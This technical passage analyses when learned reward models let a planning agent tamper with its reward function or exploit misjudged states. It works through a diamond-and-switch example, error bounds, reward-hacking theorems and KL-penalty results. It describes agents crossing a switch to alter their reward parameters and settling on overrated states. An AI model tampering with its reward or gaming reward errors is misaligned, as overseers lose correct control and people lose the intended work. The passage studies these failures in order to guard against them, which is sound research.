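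The same sampling could supply labels for a reward model. Questions about imagined states, chosen independently of what the agent is doing, would at worst shift all the answers by the same expected amount, which leaves the ranking of plans unchanged in an episode of fixed length. Sampling this way would not help with the coincidence that Hahm and colleagues planted. Their annotators judged honestly, but the problem came from the selection of responses they compared, all of which the language model had written. Breaking the link between the keyword and good responses would take comparisons that the model doesn't produce itself, such as good responses without the keyword and poor ones with it, and someone would have to suspect the keyword before writing them.

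## What a bound on the error in every state guarantees

Even a frozen reward model that does not take the reward parameters as input can lead the agent over the switch, by assigning too much reward to a state on the detour or too little to one on the direct route. Whether it does depends on how large these errors are compared with the reward the agent loses by taking the detour.

The simplest case is one in which the designers know the model's uniform error ε, the largest difference between the model and the exact function over all states:

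|R̂(s) − R(s; θₜ)| ≤ ε for every state s.

The exact function here is the one in force now, with parameters θₜ, even for states that follow tampering. A model trained on contaminated rewards, which gives 2 for a delivered diamond when the lever is down, therefore has a uniform error of at least 1, however well it fits its log. (The loss bound below is standard. The tampering condition and the calculations on the switch example are derivations added here.)

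### From the error in a state to the error in a plan

Let J(π) be the exact score of a plan π over the H remaining steps, and Ĵ(π) the score the reward model gives it. If the agent predicts states correctly, both scores add up rewards over the same states, so they differ by

Ĵ(π) − J(π) = E[sum over the H states of R̂(Sₖ) − R(Sₖ; θₜ)].

Each term lies between −ε and ε, so the sum lies between −Hε and Hε. If the agent instead plans without a fixed end and multiplies the reward k steps ahead by γᵏ, for a discount factor γ below 1, the errors add up to at most

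ε(1 + γ + γ² + …) = ε/(1 − γ).

With γ = 0.99, an error of 0.01 in every state can shift a plan's score by 1.

This is a special case of the simulation lemma, which Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh introduced in 2002 to study exploration. The lemma compares the value of one policy in two decision processes whose rewards differ by at most ε and whose transition probabilities differ by at most d, where d adds up the absolute differences over all possible next states. For rewards between 0 and 1, the classic bound is

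ε/(1 − γ) + γd/(2(1 − γ)²).

Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, showed that the second term can be far too pessimistic. The usual proof lets the model misplace a further share of the probability at every step, until it has misplaced more than there is. With γ = 0.99, d = 0.1 and exact rewards, the classic bound is 495, although no policy can earn more than 100. Their replacement,

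1/(1 − γ) − (1 − ε)/(1 − γ(1 − d/2)),

gives about 83, and they construct a pair of processes that reaches it exactly. When d is zero, both formulas reduce to ε/(1 − γ), so for errors in the reward alone the simple sum is already the best possible bound.

Errors in predicted states can do more damage than errors of the same size in the rewards, because an early mistake affects every later step. For an episode of H steps without discounting, Lobel and Parr give the classic bound as Hε + dH(H − 1)/4. Over 20 steps, this is 20ε + 95d, so a reward error of ε = 0.01 adds at most 0.2, while a transition error of d = 0.01 adds up to 0.95. The next few calculations assume the predicted states are exact.

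### How much the chosen plan can lose

The agent picks the plan π̂ that scores highest under the model. Let π* be the plan that scores highest under the exact function. The loss from using the model is J(π*) − J(π̂), which splits into three parts:

[J(π*) − Ĵ(π*)] + [Ĵ(π*) − Ĵ(π̂)] + [Ĵ(π̂) − J(π̂)].

Each outer part is the error in one plan's score, so it is at most Hε. The middle part is zero or negative, because π̂ has the highest score under the model. The loss is therefore at most 2Hε, or 2ε/(1 − γ) with discounting. The factor of 2 is there because the model's score can be too low for the best plan and too high for the plan that replaces it. One of the experiments described later uses an accept-or-reject rule with a margin of 2ε for the same reason.

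Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, reach the same bound, 2ε/(1 − γ), for agents that can rewrite themselves. In their model, the ability to self-modify does not increase the maximum loss for an agent with a slightly inaccurate utility function, and the loss does not grow over time. The agent keeps choosing what is best according to its almost correct utility function, and avoids modifications that are harmful by that measure.

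That result assumes a perfect planner. Tětek and colleagues also consider an agent with exact knowledge that settles for actions within ε of the best one. Such an agent may accept a modification whose harm lies far in the future, since discounting makes the harm look small today. Measured at step t, the worst-case loss is

min(ε/γᵗ⁻¹, 1/(1 − γ)),

which grows exponentially until nothing is left to lose. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, that takes 67 steps. These are worst cases, and the authors do not claim that every such agent would do so badly. But they give designers a reason to check how well the agent plans as well as how accurate its reward model is. For a single choice of plan the correction is easy. If the planner returns a plan whose model score is within η of the best, the middle part above can be as large as η, and the loss can reach 2Hε + η.

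### When the cost of tampering exceeds the error

The same reasoning gives a condition for tampering. Let N be the best plan without tampering, T any plan with tampering, and C the cost of tampering, which is the exact return of N minus that of the best plan with tampering. Then

Ĵ(N) ≥ J(N) − Hε,

Ĵ(T) ≤ J(T) + Hε ≤ J(N) − C + Hε,

and subtracting the second line from the first gives

Ĵ(N) − Ĵ(T) ≥ C − 2Hε.

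If C exceeds 2Hε, every plan that includes tampering scores below N, so the agent does not tamper. This holds whatever causes the errors. It holds even for a model that reads the reward parameters, as long as the model's error stays within ε for every value those parameters can take.

If C is smaller than 2Hε, an error of at most ε in every state can make the agent tamper, as long as the model can distinguish the states on the tampering plan from those on other plans. The worst model adds ε to every state on the best tampering plan and subtracts ε from every state that a plan without tampering can reach. The tampering plan then scores J(N) − C + Hε, and no plan without tampering scores above J(N) − Hε. If C equals 2Hε, the tampering plan can tie with the best plan without tampering. Not every model within the error bound has this pattern of errors, so the agent may still not tamper when C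 is smaller than 2Hε, but the bound no longer guarantees this.

A TI-ignoring agent places no value on its reward parameters, so C includes only the steps, effort or missed rewards that the detour involves, not the damage to those parameters. If the route over the switch takes no longer than the direct one, C is zero. The agent would then be indifferent between the two routes under the exact reward function, so any error in the approximation can determine which route it takes.

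Free tampering may be common, because an agent that has finished its task often has time to spare. The switch example excludes this by stipulating that all other plans are worse than the two routes. Suppose the agent could deliver the diamond by the direct route and then walk back to the switch. The diamond would stay in the goal area, so this plan would still earn the full 15 under the current function. An agent whose model overrates a lowered lever by a millionth would then go to the switch.

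A loss that is small in the agent's plan can also become large later. In the version where the switch sets θ to −1, a reward model with a uniform error of 0.06 can favour the detour. As a TI-ignoring agent plans it, the detour still loses 2, which is within the bound of 2 × 20 × 0.06 = 2.4. If someone then refits the model to the changed function, the agent keeps the diamond out of the goal area for the rest of the episode and earns 0 instead of 15 by the original function. The 2Hε bound limits the loss from the agent's plan, and the actual loss is sure to match it only if the agent carries the plan out. If the reward model stays frozen, the agent does so and the loss is 2.

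A TI-considering agent that correctly predicts its later behaviour counts the whole loss of 15 when deciding whether to cross, so it stays off this switch for any ε below 15/40 = 0.375. Everitt and Hutter say that the choice between the two agents depends on whether it matters more to protect the reward function from accidents or to let the user change it. Reward-model errors are another source of accidents, so they favour the agent that protects its reward function.

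### How accurate the model must be in the switch example

With the original switch, C = 15 − 13 = 2 and H = 20, so the general condition is

2 > 2 × 20 × ε, so ε < 2/40 = 0.05.

The designers need a reward model whose error in every state is within a twentieth of the diamond's reward. This limit is exact if the model's input includes the lever and the routes share no state before the goal. With an error bound of ε = 0.06, the worst model gives the direct route 15 − 1.2 = 13.8 and the detour 13 + 1.2 = 14.2, so the agent takes the detour and crosses the switch.

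Now suppose the model's inputs include neither θ nor the lever. A delivered diamond then looks the same to the model on both routes, and the model makes the same error g about it each time. The direct route consists of 5 steps on the way and 15 with the diamond delivered, and the detour of 7 steps on the way and 13 with the diamond delivered. Their scores are

direct route: 15(1 + g) + (errors on 5 steps),

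detour: 13(1 + g) + (errors on 7 steps).

In the difference, 13 of the errors about the delivered diamond cancel:

Ĵ(direct) − Ĵ(detour) = 2 + 2g + (errors on 5 steps) − (errors on 7 steps).

At worst, g is −ε, the 5 errors are −ε each and the 7 errors are +ε each. This leaves 2 − 2ε − 5ε − 7ε = 2 − 14ε, which is positive when ε is below 1/7, or about 0.143. The agent now stays off the switch with almost three times the error that the general bound allows. (A longer route over the switch would need a larger error still, because it gives up more reward.)

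The gap widens in longer episodes because errors that depend on the lever accumulate, as the constant bonus did. When the lever is hidden, however, each additional step adds the same reward and the same error to both routes. The table gives the error at which the agent may start to tamper, and includes two patterns of error from the previous section.

| What the model gets wrong | 20 steps | 200 steps |
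|---|---|---|
| Any state, by up to ε, with the lever visible | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| A constant bonus while the lever is down | 0.105 | 0.010 |
| A fraction of the doubling, learned from contaminated labels | 0.154 | 0.010 |
| Any state, by up to ε, with θ and the lever hidden | 0.143 | 0.143 |

Removing the traces of tampering from the inputs thus helps more here than making the model ten times as accurate, at least over 200 steps. But it helps only to the extent that the designers find all the traces and both routes end in the same state.

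The uniform error can also overstate how bad a model is. In an episode of fixed length, a model that overrates every state by the same amount, say 0.5, adds the same total to every plan, so the agent's choice doesn't change. Only the spread of the errors matters, so the ε in these conditions can be half the difference between the largest and smallest errors. For example, the constant bonus in the second row causes errors from 0 to w, which gives an ε of w/2. The general bound then permits w up to 0.1, close to the actual threshold of 0.105.

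All these figures depend on the designers knowing an error limit that holds in every state, including unvisited states that follow tampering. Testing on data normally gives only an average error, which is much less informative.

### Whether the model can at least keep policies in order

The 2Hε bound allows errors in the model's scores as long as the loss stays small. A different kind of guarantee would allow errors in how much better the model rates one policy than another, but not in which it rates better. An agent that improved its policy according to the model would then never make it worse according to the exact function.

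Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when this is possible. They call two reward functions hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

If no such pair exists, the reward functions are unhackable. One of them may still assign equal values to two policies when the other assigns them different values.

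Their main theorem applies to sets of policies that contain an open set, which roughly means that the action probabilities of some policy in the set can all be changed slightly in any direction without leaving the set. If two reward functions are unhackable on such a set, and neither rates all its policies equally, they rank the policies identically. So if a reward model wrongly rates two policies in the set as equal, but doesn't rate all of them equally, it must reverse the order of some other pair.

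The reason is that a policy's value is linear in its visit counts, the expected discounted number of times it takes each action in each state. The value is the sum of each count multiplied by the corresponding reward. If two reward functions order the policies differently, some small change in the visit counts raises the value under one and lowers it under the other. In an open set of policies, that change leads to another policy in the set.

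In the switch example, such a reversal appears once the agent may choose at random. If the model adds a bonus of 0.01 for each step with the lever down, it scores the direct route at 15 and the detour at 13.19, which is the correct order. A policy that takes the direct route with probability 0.87 and otherwise does nothing, which earns 0, has an expected return of 0.87 × 15 = 13.05 under both functions. This is higher than the detour's return under the exact function (13) but lower than its return under the model (13.19).

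This reversal does not harm an agent that looks for the best plan, because the direct route still scores highest. It also shows how a bound on loss can hold even when the model ranks some policies in the wrong order, since the bound only requires that the reversals be small. If the exact returns of two policies differ by more than 2Hε, the model must rank them correctly, by the same subtraction as in the tampering condition. Here 2Hε is 0.4, and the two policies differ by only 0.05. An open set usually contains pairs of policies whose returns are arbitrarily close, so no positive ε rules out every reversal.

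Skalse and colleagues show that the theorem also covers the set of all policies within some margin of the best, so considering only good policies does not help. They show that it covers the set of all nearly deterministic policies too.

### The exception for finite sets

When the set of policies is finite, two reward functions can be unhackable without ranking all policies the same way. Skalse and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that can clean any combination of three rooms, each with a true reward of 1. A proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen never reverses the true ranking of two policies, although it ties some that the true reward ranks differently. A proxy that rewards cleaning only the attic can reverse the ranking, because it scores cleaning the attic alone above cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen.

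Their second theorem states that, for any finite set of policies in which at least two differ in their visit counts, every reward function is unhackable with respect to some other reward function that neither orders the policies identically nor rates them all the same. To prove it, they gradually change the original reward function and stop when two policies tie, just before their order would reverse. The reward function at that point is the one the theorem requires.

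*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) found a gap in this argument. The theorem also requires that the visit counts do not all lie on one line. If they do, any reward function rises along the line, falls along it or is constant, so tying two policies with different visit counts ties all of them. Two points always lie on a line, so the condition fails when the direct route and the detour are the only options. A reward model then ranks them correctly, reverses them or ties them, and none of these gives the partner that the original theorem guaranteed. If doing nothing is a third option, the condition holds. A model could then rate both routes at 15 and doing nothing at 0, which reverses no pair.

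That model would still be a poor safeguard against tampering, because the agent might break the tie in favour of the switch. The theorem also shows only that a suitable partner exists, and training may not find it. For a finite set of policies, the uniform error gives a more direct guarantee. If 2Hε is smaller than the smallest gap between any two policies' exact returns, the model ranks them all correctly. For the direct route, the detour and doing nothing, the smallest gap is 2, so any ε below 0.05 is enough.

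Skalse and colleagues conclude from these results that learned reward functions are almost certainly hackable and so cannot be safely optimised. They recommend using them to train a policy in a controlled setting, then validating the policy before deployment. Validation is sensible, but the theorem does not support so strong a conclusion, since a hackable model may misorder only pairs of policies whose true values hardly differ. Skalse and colleagues call their definition arguably too strict and write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". They suggest a looser version that would count a reversal only if the policies' true values differ by more than some threshold. A model with uniform error ε meets that standard with a threshold of 2Hε.

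### Errors in the predicted states

A current-RF agent must also predict which states its plans lead to, and outside small test worlds it learns to do this from data too. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* extends the impossibility result to these predictions. It calls two transition models exploitable if, for a fixed reward function, some policy has a higher value than another under one model and a lower value under the other. On any set of policies that contains an open set, two transition models are exploitable unless both give the same ordering of all the policies or one gives every policy the same value.

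The earlier proof does not carry over, because a policy's value is not linear in the transition probabilities. The new proof compares how the value under each model changes as the action probabilities change. If at some policy the two values do not increase in the same direction, a small step raises one and lowers the other. If they increase in the same direction throughout an open region, the algebraic form of the value function implies that both models rank all policies in the same order. The same argument works for reward functions and gives the theorem of Skalse and colleagues as a special case.

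The paper finds no counterpart to the exception for finite sets. Its counterexample has two states, equally likely at the start, and a reward of 1 for taking the right action in each. One policy is right in both states, another is wrong in both, and a third is right in only one. The third policy ranks between the other two under every transition model. Because the order never changes, the partner that the theorem would require cannot exist. A wrong transition model also can't mislead anyone about the order in this case, so the result is milder than it may sound. It remains open whether some general condition guarantees such partners for finite sets.

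The paper then asks how far ahead an agent can plan if small reversals don't matter. Let τ be the tolerated size of a reversal, and let δ be the largest share of probability that the learned transitions misplace in any one step (half of d above). A reversal counts only if each model prefers its favourite by more than τ. For rewards between 0 and 1, there are no such reversals as long as the effective horizon 1/(1 − γ) is at most

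h(τ, δ) = [(1 + τ) + √((1 − τ)² + 4τ/δ)] / 2.

The paper calls this the safe horizon. Its proof sets Lobel and Parr's bound for exact rewards equal to τ and solves for the horizon. The formula is tight, so at any longer horizon some pair of models produces a reversal larger than τ. With τ = 1 and δ = 0.01, the safe horizon is 11 steps. Making the predictions a hundred times as accurate, with δ = 0.0001, extends it only about ninefold, to 101 steps. As a rule of thumb, any horizon below √(τ/δ) is safe.

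Ruling out large reversals would not by itself protect an agent that acts on any difference in score. Suppose tampering really reduces value by 5, but the learned transitions make it look better by 0.1. With τ = 1 this doesn't count as a reversal, yet the agent tampers and loses 5. This cannot happen within the safe horizon, because the proof gives a stronger result: the value of each policy is off by at most τ. By the same argument as for rewards, the agent then loses at most 2τ. With exact rewards, δ = 0.01 and an effective horizon of up to 11 steps, the agent will not tamper if tampering reduces value by more than 2.

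## Small average error and the states missing from the training data

The bounds above start from a limit on the model's error in every state, but training and testing give designers only an average. Training reduces a model's error on examples drawn from some distribution, and testing measures the error on fresh examples from the same distribution. States that rarely occur there hardly affect either number, and states that follow tampering are likely to be among them. (Calculations that the text does not credit to a source are derivations added here.)

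### Why a limit for every state is rarely available

Even with plenty of data everywhere, the largest error can be far above the average. In *Learning ReLU networks to high uniform accuracy is intractable*, Berner, Grohs and Voigtlaender (2022) trained a neural network on 1,000 random points from a wavy function of one input. The average error was 0.0028 and the largest was 0.19, almost 70 times as large.

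Their main result covers every possible learning method, including those that use earlier answers to choose each sample point. If a method knows only that the target is a ReLU network (a common type of neural network) of a given size, the number of samples it needs to guarantee a given accuracy everywhere grows exponentially with the number of input variables and the network's depth. With 15 input variables, seven layers and weights of at most 2, an accuracy of about 0.001 everywhere would take more samples than there are atoms in the universe. For the same accuracy on average, the number of samples grows only polynomially with the number of input variables.

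The guarantee has to hold for the hardest function in the class, so designers who know more about their reward function can do better. If they know that the reward is θ times the number of delivered diamonds, a single exact example with a delivered diamond is enough to find θ and calculate the reward in every state. But designers mostly train reward models for tasks where they can't write down such a formula.

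### How wrong a model can be about a rare state

Let D(s) be the probability that a training example shows state s, and let ε now stand for the average error:

ε = sum over all states s of D(s) × |R̂(s) − R(s; θₜ)|.

No term in this sum is negative, so no single term can exceed ε. The error in a state with probability p is therefore at most ε/p, and it can be that large if the model is right everywhere else. If p is zero, the state adds nothing to the sum, so the only limit on its error is the range of rewards, which applies only if the designers cap the model's output.

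Many training methods minimise the squared error instead. By the same argument, a root-mean-square error of ε limits the error in the state to ε/√p. This bound is tighter but still weak if the state is rare.

| Share of the data, p | Largest possible error if the average error is 0.01 | Largest possible error if the root-mean-square error is 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.03 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.1 |
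| 0.0001 | 100 | 1 |
| 0 | no limit | no limit |

In the switch example, suppose the training data contain no state in which the agent stands on the switch. The model is exact on all the data, so its measured error is zero, but it happens to give a reward of 1 for standing there. An agent that reaches the switch at step 2 and stays until step 20 scores 19 under this model, while the direct route scores 15 and the detour 14. The agent therefore stays on the switch and never delivers the diamond. It earns 0 under the exact function, so it loses the full 15.

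Hiding θ and the lever from the model would not prevent this, because the agent's position is a legitimate input. As with the overrated lever, the doubling of θ is only a side effect.

Adding a few examples of the switch to the training data is of limited help, because a large error on a rare state barely changes the average error. Standing on the switch beats the direct route once the model overrates the switch by more than 15/19, or about 0.79. If the switch makes up one in 10,000 training examples, an error of that size adds only about 0.00008 to the average error. A test on 10,000 random examples has about a 37% chance of including no examples of the switch.

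Precautions against tampering during data collection make this problem worse. Designers may keep the agent away from the reward program, or stop an episode at the first sign of tampering and discard it. Both precautions lower p for the states that involve tampering. A later, more capable agent may also reach states that no earlier agent could, and p is zero for those states. A low measured error is therefore very poor evidence that the approximate reward function is accurate in tampering states, even though it is good evidence of accuracy during ordinary work.

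Tests of reward models for language models have a similar weakness, because they usually measure accuracy on ready-made collections of ranked answers. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher* (2025) warns that this accuracy can be misleading when the answers that training produces differ substantially from those in the collection.

### When a low average error is enough

Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025), in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, ask which data distributions rule out such failures. They measure the error as an average over pairs of states and actions, relative to the range of the true rewards. They measure the resulting policy's regret as its shortfall from the best policy, divided by the gap between the best and worst policies. In the switch example, the best plan earns 15 and the worst earns 0, so the detour has a regret of 2/15, or about 0.13, and standing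 on the switch has a regret of 1.

For a given error ε and regret limit L, a data distribution is safe if, for every reward model with average error at most ε, every policy that is optimal under that model has regret below L. A single reward model that fails this condition makes the distribution unsafe, however unlikely training is to produce it.

Their first theorem shows that if the data give every state-action pair some positive probability, then for any regret limit above zero, a small enough average error makes the distribution safe. The logic is the same as for the ε/p limit. As the average error shrinks, the error in even the rarest state must shrink too, until policies that score well under the model also score well enough under the true function.

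The required average error, ε, can be tiny. If the rarest state has probability p, the uniform error is at most ε/p, and the loss bound from the previous section becomes 2Hε/p. To rule out the detour in the switch example, ε must be below 0.05p. In a world with a million states, the rarest has a probability of at most one in a million, so ε would have to be below 0.00000005 even if the data covered every state equally. Fluri and colleagues derive their own limit, which also shrinks in proportion to the smallest probability, and show that it is close to the best possible. They conclude that training to such precision is infeasible in most realistic settings.

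### When it is not enough

In practice, designers accept some fixed error ε, such as 1%. Fluri and colleagues show that, for any fixed error and regret limit, a data distribution is unsafe if it gives too little probability to the state-action pairs that some bad policy visits. Suppose a reward model gives the maximum reward to all of those pairs and is exact elsewhere. The error on any pair is at most the full range of rewards, so the average error, as a fraction of that range, is at most the share of the data that falls on those pairs. If that share is below ε, the model passes the accuracy test. Under this model, the bad policy gets the maximum reward at every step, so no other policy can score higher.

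This condition is sufficient but not necessary. In the switch example, every plan begins in the same well-sampled state, so the data cover part of the bad plan, but an error on the switch alone is still enough.

No data distribution is safe when there are enough bad policies and no two of them have a state-action pair in common. The fractions of the data that cover each policy add up to at most 1, so if there are more than 1/ε policies, at least one is covered by less than ε of the data. For an error ε of 1%, 101 such policies are enough. Fluri and colleagues argue that chatbots come close to this situation. A chatbot can answer a dangerous question in very many styles, for instance with a cat emoji in place of every space, and the training data can't include many examples of each. A reward model could rate answers in one of these styles highly with almost no effect on its measured error.

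They also give an exact test for agents that simply maximise the learned reward. A distribution is safe if and only if its probabilities satisfy a set of linear inequalities. In the switch example, one inequality requires the switch's share of the data to exceed 19ε/15. With an average error of 1%, the agent would have to be standing on the switch in more than about 1.27% of the examples. But computing all the inequalities requires the true reward function and the workings of the environment. Designers who knew the true reward function wouldn't need a reward model, so the test is useful mainly in theory and in toy examples.

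Collecting more data from the same distribution may not help either. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, show that a reward model fitted to human comparisons converges to the true reward in the directions the data cover as the number of comparisons grows. But for any number of comparisons, there are problems where the policy that maximises the estimated reward earns on average at least 0.1 less true reward than the best policy.

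Other results put a number on how far a policy strays from the data. In *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026), Tang, Chen and He prove that the error in a policy's expected reward is at most

C × (root-mean-square error on the training data),

where C² is the sum, over everything the policy may do, of (its probability under the policy)² / (its probability in the data). A policy that behaves like the data has C = 1. The plan of standing on the switch spends 19 of its 20 steps there. If the switch makes up one in 10,000 training examples, C is about 95, and a root-mean-square error of 0.01 allows an error of 0.95 per step, or 19 over the episode. If the switch is absent from the data, C is infinite, and the theorem no longer applies.

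These are worst cases, and Fluri and colleagues call their results weak evidence about current methods, since deep learning often does better than its worst case. A network that has seen hundreds of empty squares with a reward of 0 will probably give the switch a reward near 0, so an error of 0.79 there would be surprising. But a much smaller error could change the choice of an agent that is nearly indifferent between two plans, and a measured average error does not show how the network behaves on the switch.

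### What a penalty for leaving the data changes

When designers train a language model with reinforcement learning, they usually penalise the new policy for departing from a reference policy, typically the model before that training. The usual measure of departure is the KL divergence, which is the average of log(new probability / reference probability) over the new policy's outputs. If the penalty has weight 1/β, the best policy multiplies each output's reference probability by e^(β × reward) and rescales the results to add up to 1. A larger β weakens the penalty and so allows stronger optimisation.

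With such a penalty, Fluri and colleagues still find that a small enough error is safe if the data cover everything, but the guarantee is weaker. It ensures only that training doesn't leave the policy worse than the reference policy, and it holds only if the reference policy isn't already optimal for the penalised true reward. If the data barely cover some worst-possible policy, the distribution is unsafe, because a reward model can overrate that policy enough to outweigh the penalty.

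A separate proof covers reinforcement learning from human feedback, where the reference policy generates the answers that people compare. The data are unsafe if every prompt has at least one poor answer that the reference policy is sufficiently unlikely to give. To raise an answer's probability from p to about one half, the reward model must overrate it by about log(1/p)/β, where β is the weight on the KL penalty. This adds only p × log(1/p)/β to the average error. That amount tends to zero as p does, because the overrating needed grows only with the logarithm of 1/p, while the answer's weight in the average is p.

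*How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) analyses a simple case in which a learned judge overrates rare bad outputs. Suppose the reference model gives a bad output once in 1,000 times. The true reward is 0 for good outputs and −1 for bad ones, but the judge gives bad outputs +1. The judge's mean squared error is only 0.004. Optimisation raises the share of bad outputs from 0.1% to 13% with β = 5, and to 96% with β = 10.

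Expert labels on typical outputs do little to correct this. Suppose there are 100 equally likely bad outputs, each appearing on average once in 100,000 samples. After 100,000 labels, about 37 will still be unlabelled. Even if every label fully corrects the judge on the output it covers, those 37 will make up about 89% of outputs after optimisation with β = 10. Dandapanthula and colleagues propose drawing the labels from a distribution that favours outputs that optimisation might amplify.

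How high the learned reward can go also matters. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) show that a KL penalty can fail when the reward error is heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values become rare more slowly than any exponential. Suppose the reference policy produces an error above 1,000 with a probability of one in a million. Raising that probability to one in 1,000 increases the average learned reward by at least about 1, with a KL divergence of only 0.006. If the original probability were e^(−1000), as with an exponential tail, raising it to one in 1,000 would require a KL divergence of 0.99. They also prove that when errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, weakening the penalty can raise true quality without limit, provided quality has no upper limit. The two open-source reward models they tested appeared light-tailed. Capping the learned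 reward rules out the heavy-tailed failure.

An agent's learning method can also protect it from errors in its reward function. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) studies policy gradient, a method that gradually raises the probability of outputs that score well. An output's influence on each update is proportional to its current probability. The paper proves that wrong rewards for initially improbable outputs make little difference over a limited training time, even if every output enters the update. The proof covers a simplified policy with one prompt. The highest initial probability it allows for these outputs shrinks exponentially with training time T, in proportion to e^(−10T) when the vectors describing the outputs have length at most 1. For reward errors of up to 1 and a 1% change in the final policy, doubling the training time from 1 to 2 lowers this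 limit from about 9 in 10 million to 4 in 100 billion.

A current-RF agent that searches over all plans has no such protection. It compares plans by their scores, so it will choose a plan that nobody has tried over the direct route if the untried plan scores higher.

### Errors that more data does not remove

Better coverage would reduce the errors discussed so far. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) describes an error that would remain even with unlimited data about every state. Someone who picks vegetables over ice cream may enjoy vegetables, or may dislike them and want to stay healthy. A learning method that ignores the second possibility rewards eating vegetables as an end in itself, even when the person values it only as a means to health.

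The decision process has three states. The common state has reward 0, the instrumental goal has reward −1 and the terminal goal has a large reward M. At each step the agent chooses to move or stay. A move out of the common state succeeds only with a small probability u (ε in the paper). A move from the instrumental goal always leads to the terminal goal, and from there the agent returns to the common state. The process never ends, and the best policy is the one with the highest average reward per step.

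A policy that always moves earns u(M − 1)/(1 + 2u) per step. The worst policy moves to the instrumental goal and stays there, earning −1 per step.

With M = 20 and u = 1/15, the best policy spends 15 of every 17 steps in the common state and one in each of the others, for an average reward of 19/17, or about 1.12. Suppose a reward model is exact except that it gives the instrumental goal x instead of −1. Staying there then scores x per step and always moving scores (x + 20)/17, so once x exceeds 1.25, the worst policy (staying) scores higher than the best (always moving). In data from the best policy, an error of that size averages 0.13 per step, or 0.6% of the reward range.

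Marklund and colleagues then show how learning from preferences can produce such an error. They assume that people who compare two short clips of behaviour consider both the rewards in each clip and the value of its last state, while the standard learning method assumes that people consider only the rewards. The value V of a state is the total future reward it leads to under the best policy, relative to the average. In the numerical case, V is 16.8 higher for the instrumental goal than for the common state, because the terminal goal comes next.

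Suppose every comparison shows two single steps from the same starting state, one to s and one to s′. The starting state's reward cancels, so the probability of each choice depends on V(s) − V(s′). The learning method models this probability using R̂(s) − R̂(s′) instead. With unlimited comparisons that link all the states, the learned reward therefore equals V plus a constant. In the numerical case, the learned reward gives 16.8 per step for staying at the instrumental goal and about 2.1 per step for always moving.

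For every u between 0 and 1, they prove that optimising this learned reward gives the worst possible policy, with an average of −1, whenever

M > (1 + u + u²)/(1 − u²).

For u = 1/15, the condition is that M exceeds 1.08. The trip to the terminal goal is worth making only if M exceeds 1, so when u is small, the condition holds in nearly every case where the trip is worthwhile.

With longer clips, the learned reward is a mixture of reward and value. If it equals (1 − κ)R + κV, apart from a change of scale or an added constant, the outcome is again the worst possible for large enough M and small enough u. The proof shows that M > 9/κ² and u < κ/3 suffice, so a 10% share of value produces the worst outcome when M is above 900 and u is below 1/30. These conditions are stricter than necessary, since a share of about 13% is enough when M = 20 and u = 1/15.

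More comparisons bring the model closer to the wrong function here, whereas they would reduce the effect of random errors in human judgments. Testing on new comparisons doesn't reveal the problem, because V predicts people's choices perfectly. The errors also accumulate along a plan instead of canceling. Independent errors of typical size σ in 19 different states partly cancel and add up to about 4.4σ, while a single error of size σ that the agent collects 19 times adds up to 19σ.

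Marklund and colleagues point to an experiment by Ibarz and colleagues (2018) with the video game Montezuma's Revenge, in which the agent has to cross a ladder to reach a key. The agent trained on a learned reward function stayed at the top of the ladder. This behavior is gaming, which the current-RF guarantee does not cover.

The theorems about the worst policy apply only to the three-state process, but Marklund and colleagues expect similar failures wherever the agent can't visit high-reward states often but can easily stay in a promising state that gives little reward itself. In the switch example, the agent can visit high-reward states often, because a delivered diamond earns reward at every remaining step. An agent that mistook value for reward would therefore still take the direct route.

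## Whether errors give the agent a reason to seek misjudged states

A planning agent doesn't run into its reward model's errors at random. It compares plans by their model scores, so an error that raises a plan's score makes the agent more likely to choose that plan. (Calculations that the text does not credit to a source are again derivations added here.)

### Splitting a plan's score into reward and error

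Let e(s) = R̂(s) − R(s; θₜ) be the model's error in state s, which is positive if the state is overestimated. Adding up over the states that a plan π visits gives

Ĵ(π) = J(π) + Err(π),

where Err(π) is the expected sum of the errors along the plan. In the switch example, take again the model that gives a reward of 1 for standing on the switch and is otherwise exact.

| Plan | Exact return | Summed errors | Model score |
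|---|---|---|---|
| Direct route | 15 | 0 | 15 |
| Detour over the switch | 13 | 1 | 14 |
| Standing on the switch | 0 | 19 | 19 |

The agent stands on the switch because a unit of error counts as much as a unit of reward, and 19 units of error outweigh 15 units of reward.

The identity also limits what the agent can give up. The chosen plan π̂ scores at least as high as the best plan π*, so

Err(π̂) − Err(π*) ≥ J(π*) − J(π̂).

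Whatever the agent loses in exact return, it gains at least as much in errors. Here it loses 15 and gains 19.

### Where the error sits in the diagram

To show the error in the causal influence diagram, split the reward for S₂ into two nodes, the exact reward R(S₂; θ₁) and the error e(S₂). An arrow runs from S₂ to each of them, which gives the path

A₁ → S₂ → e(S₂) → score.

The diagram now admits an instrumental goal on the error under the path rule. The example in the table above also meets the formal test for one, because the score for standing on the switch would fall from 19 to 0 if only the summed errors were changed to their value on the direct route. If the model instead overrated every state by 0.5, the errors would add up to 10 whatever the agent did, and the example would not meet the test for an instrumental goal even though the path exists.

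The usual diagram doesn't show the agent's motive to reach overestimated states because it has no separate node for the error. The agent's action affects the error through A₁ → S₂ → R₂, the same path the designers want the agent to use. Current-RF optimization removes the motive to change θ by cutting an arrow. Cutting the arrow from S₂ to R₂ would remove the motive to reach overestimated states, but it would also leave the agent with no reason to fetch the diamond.

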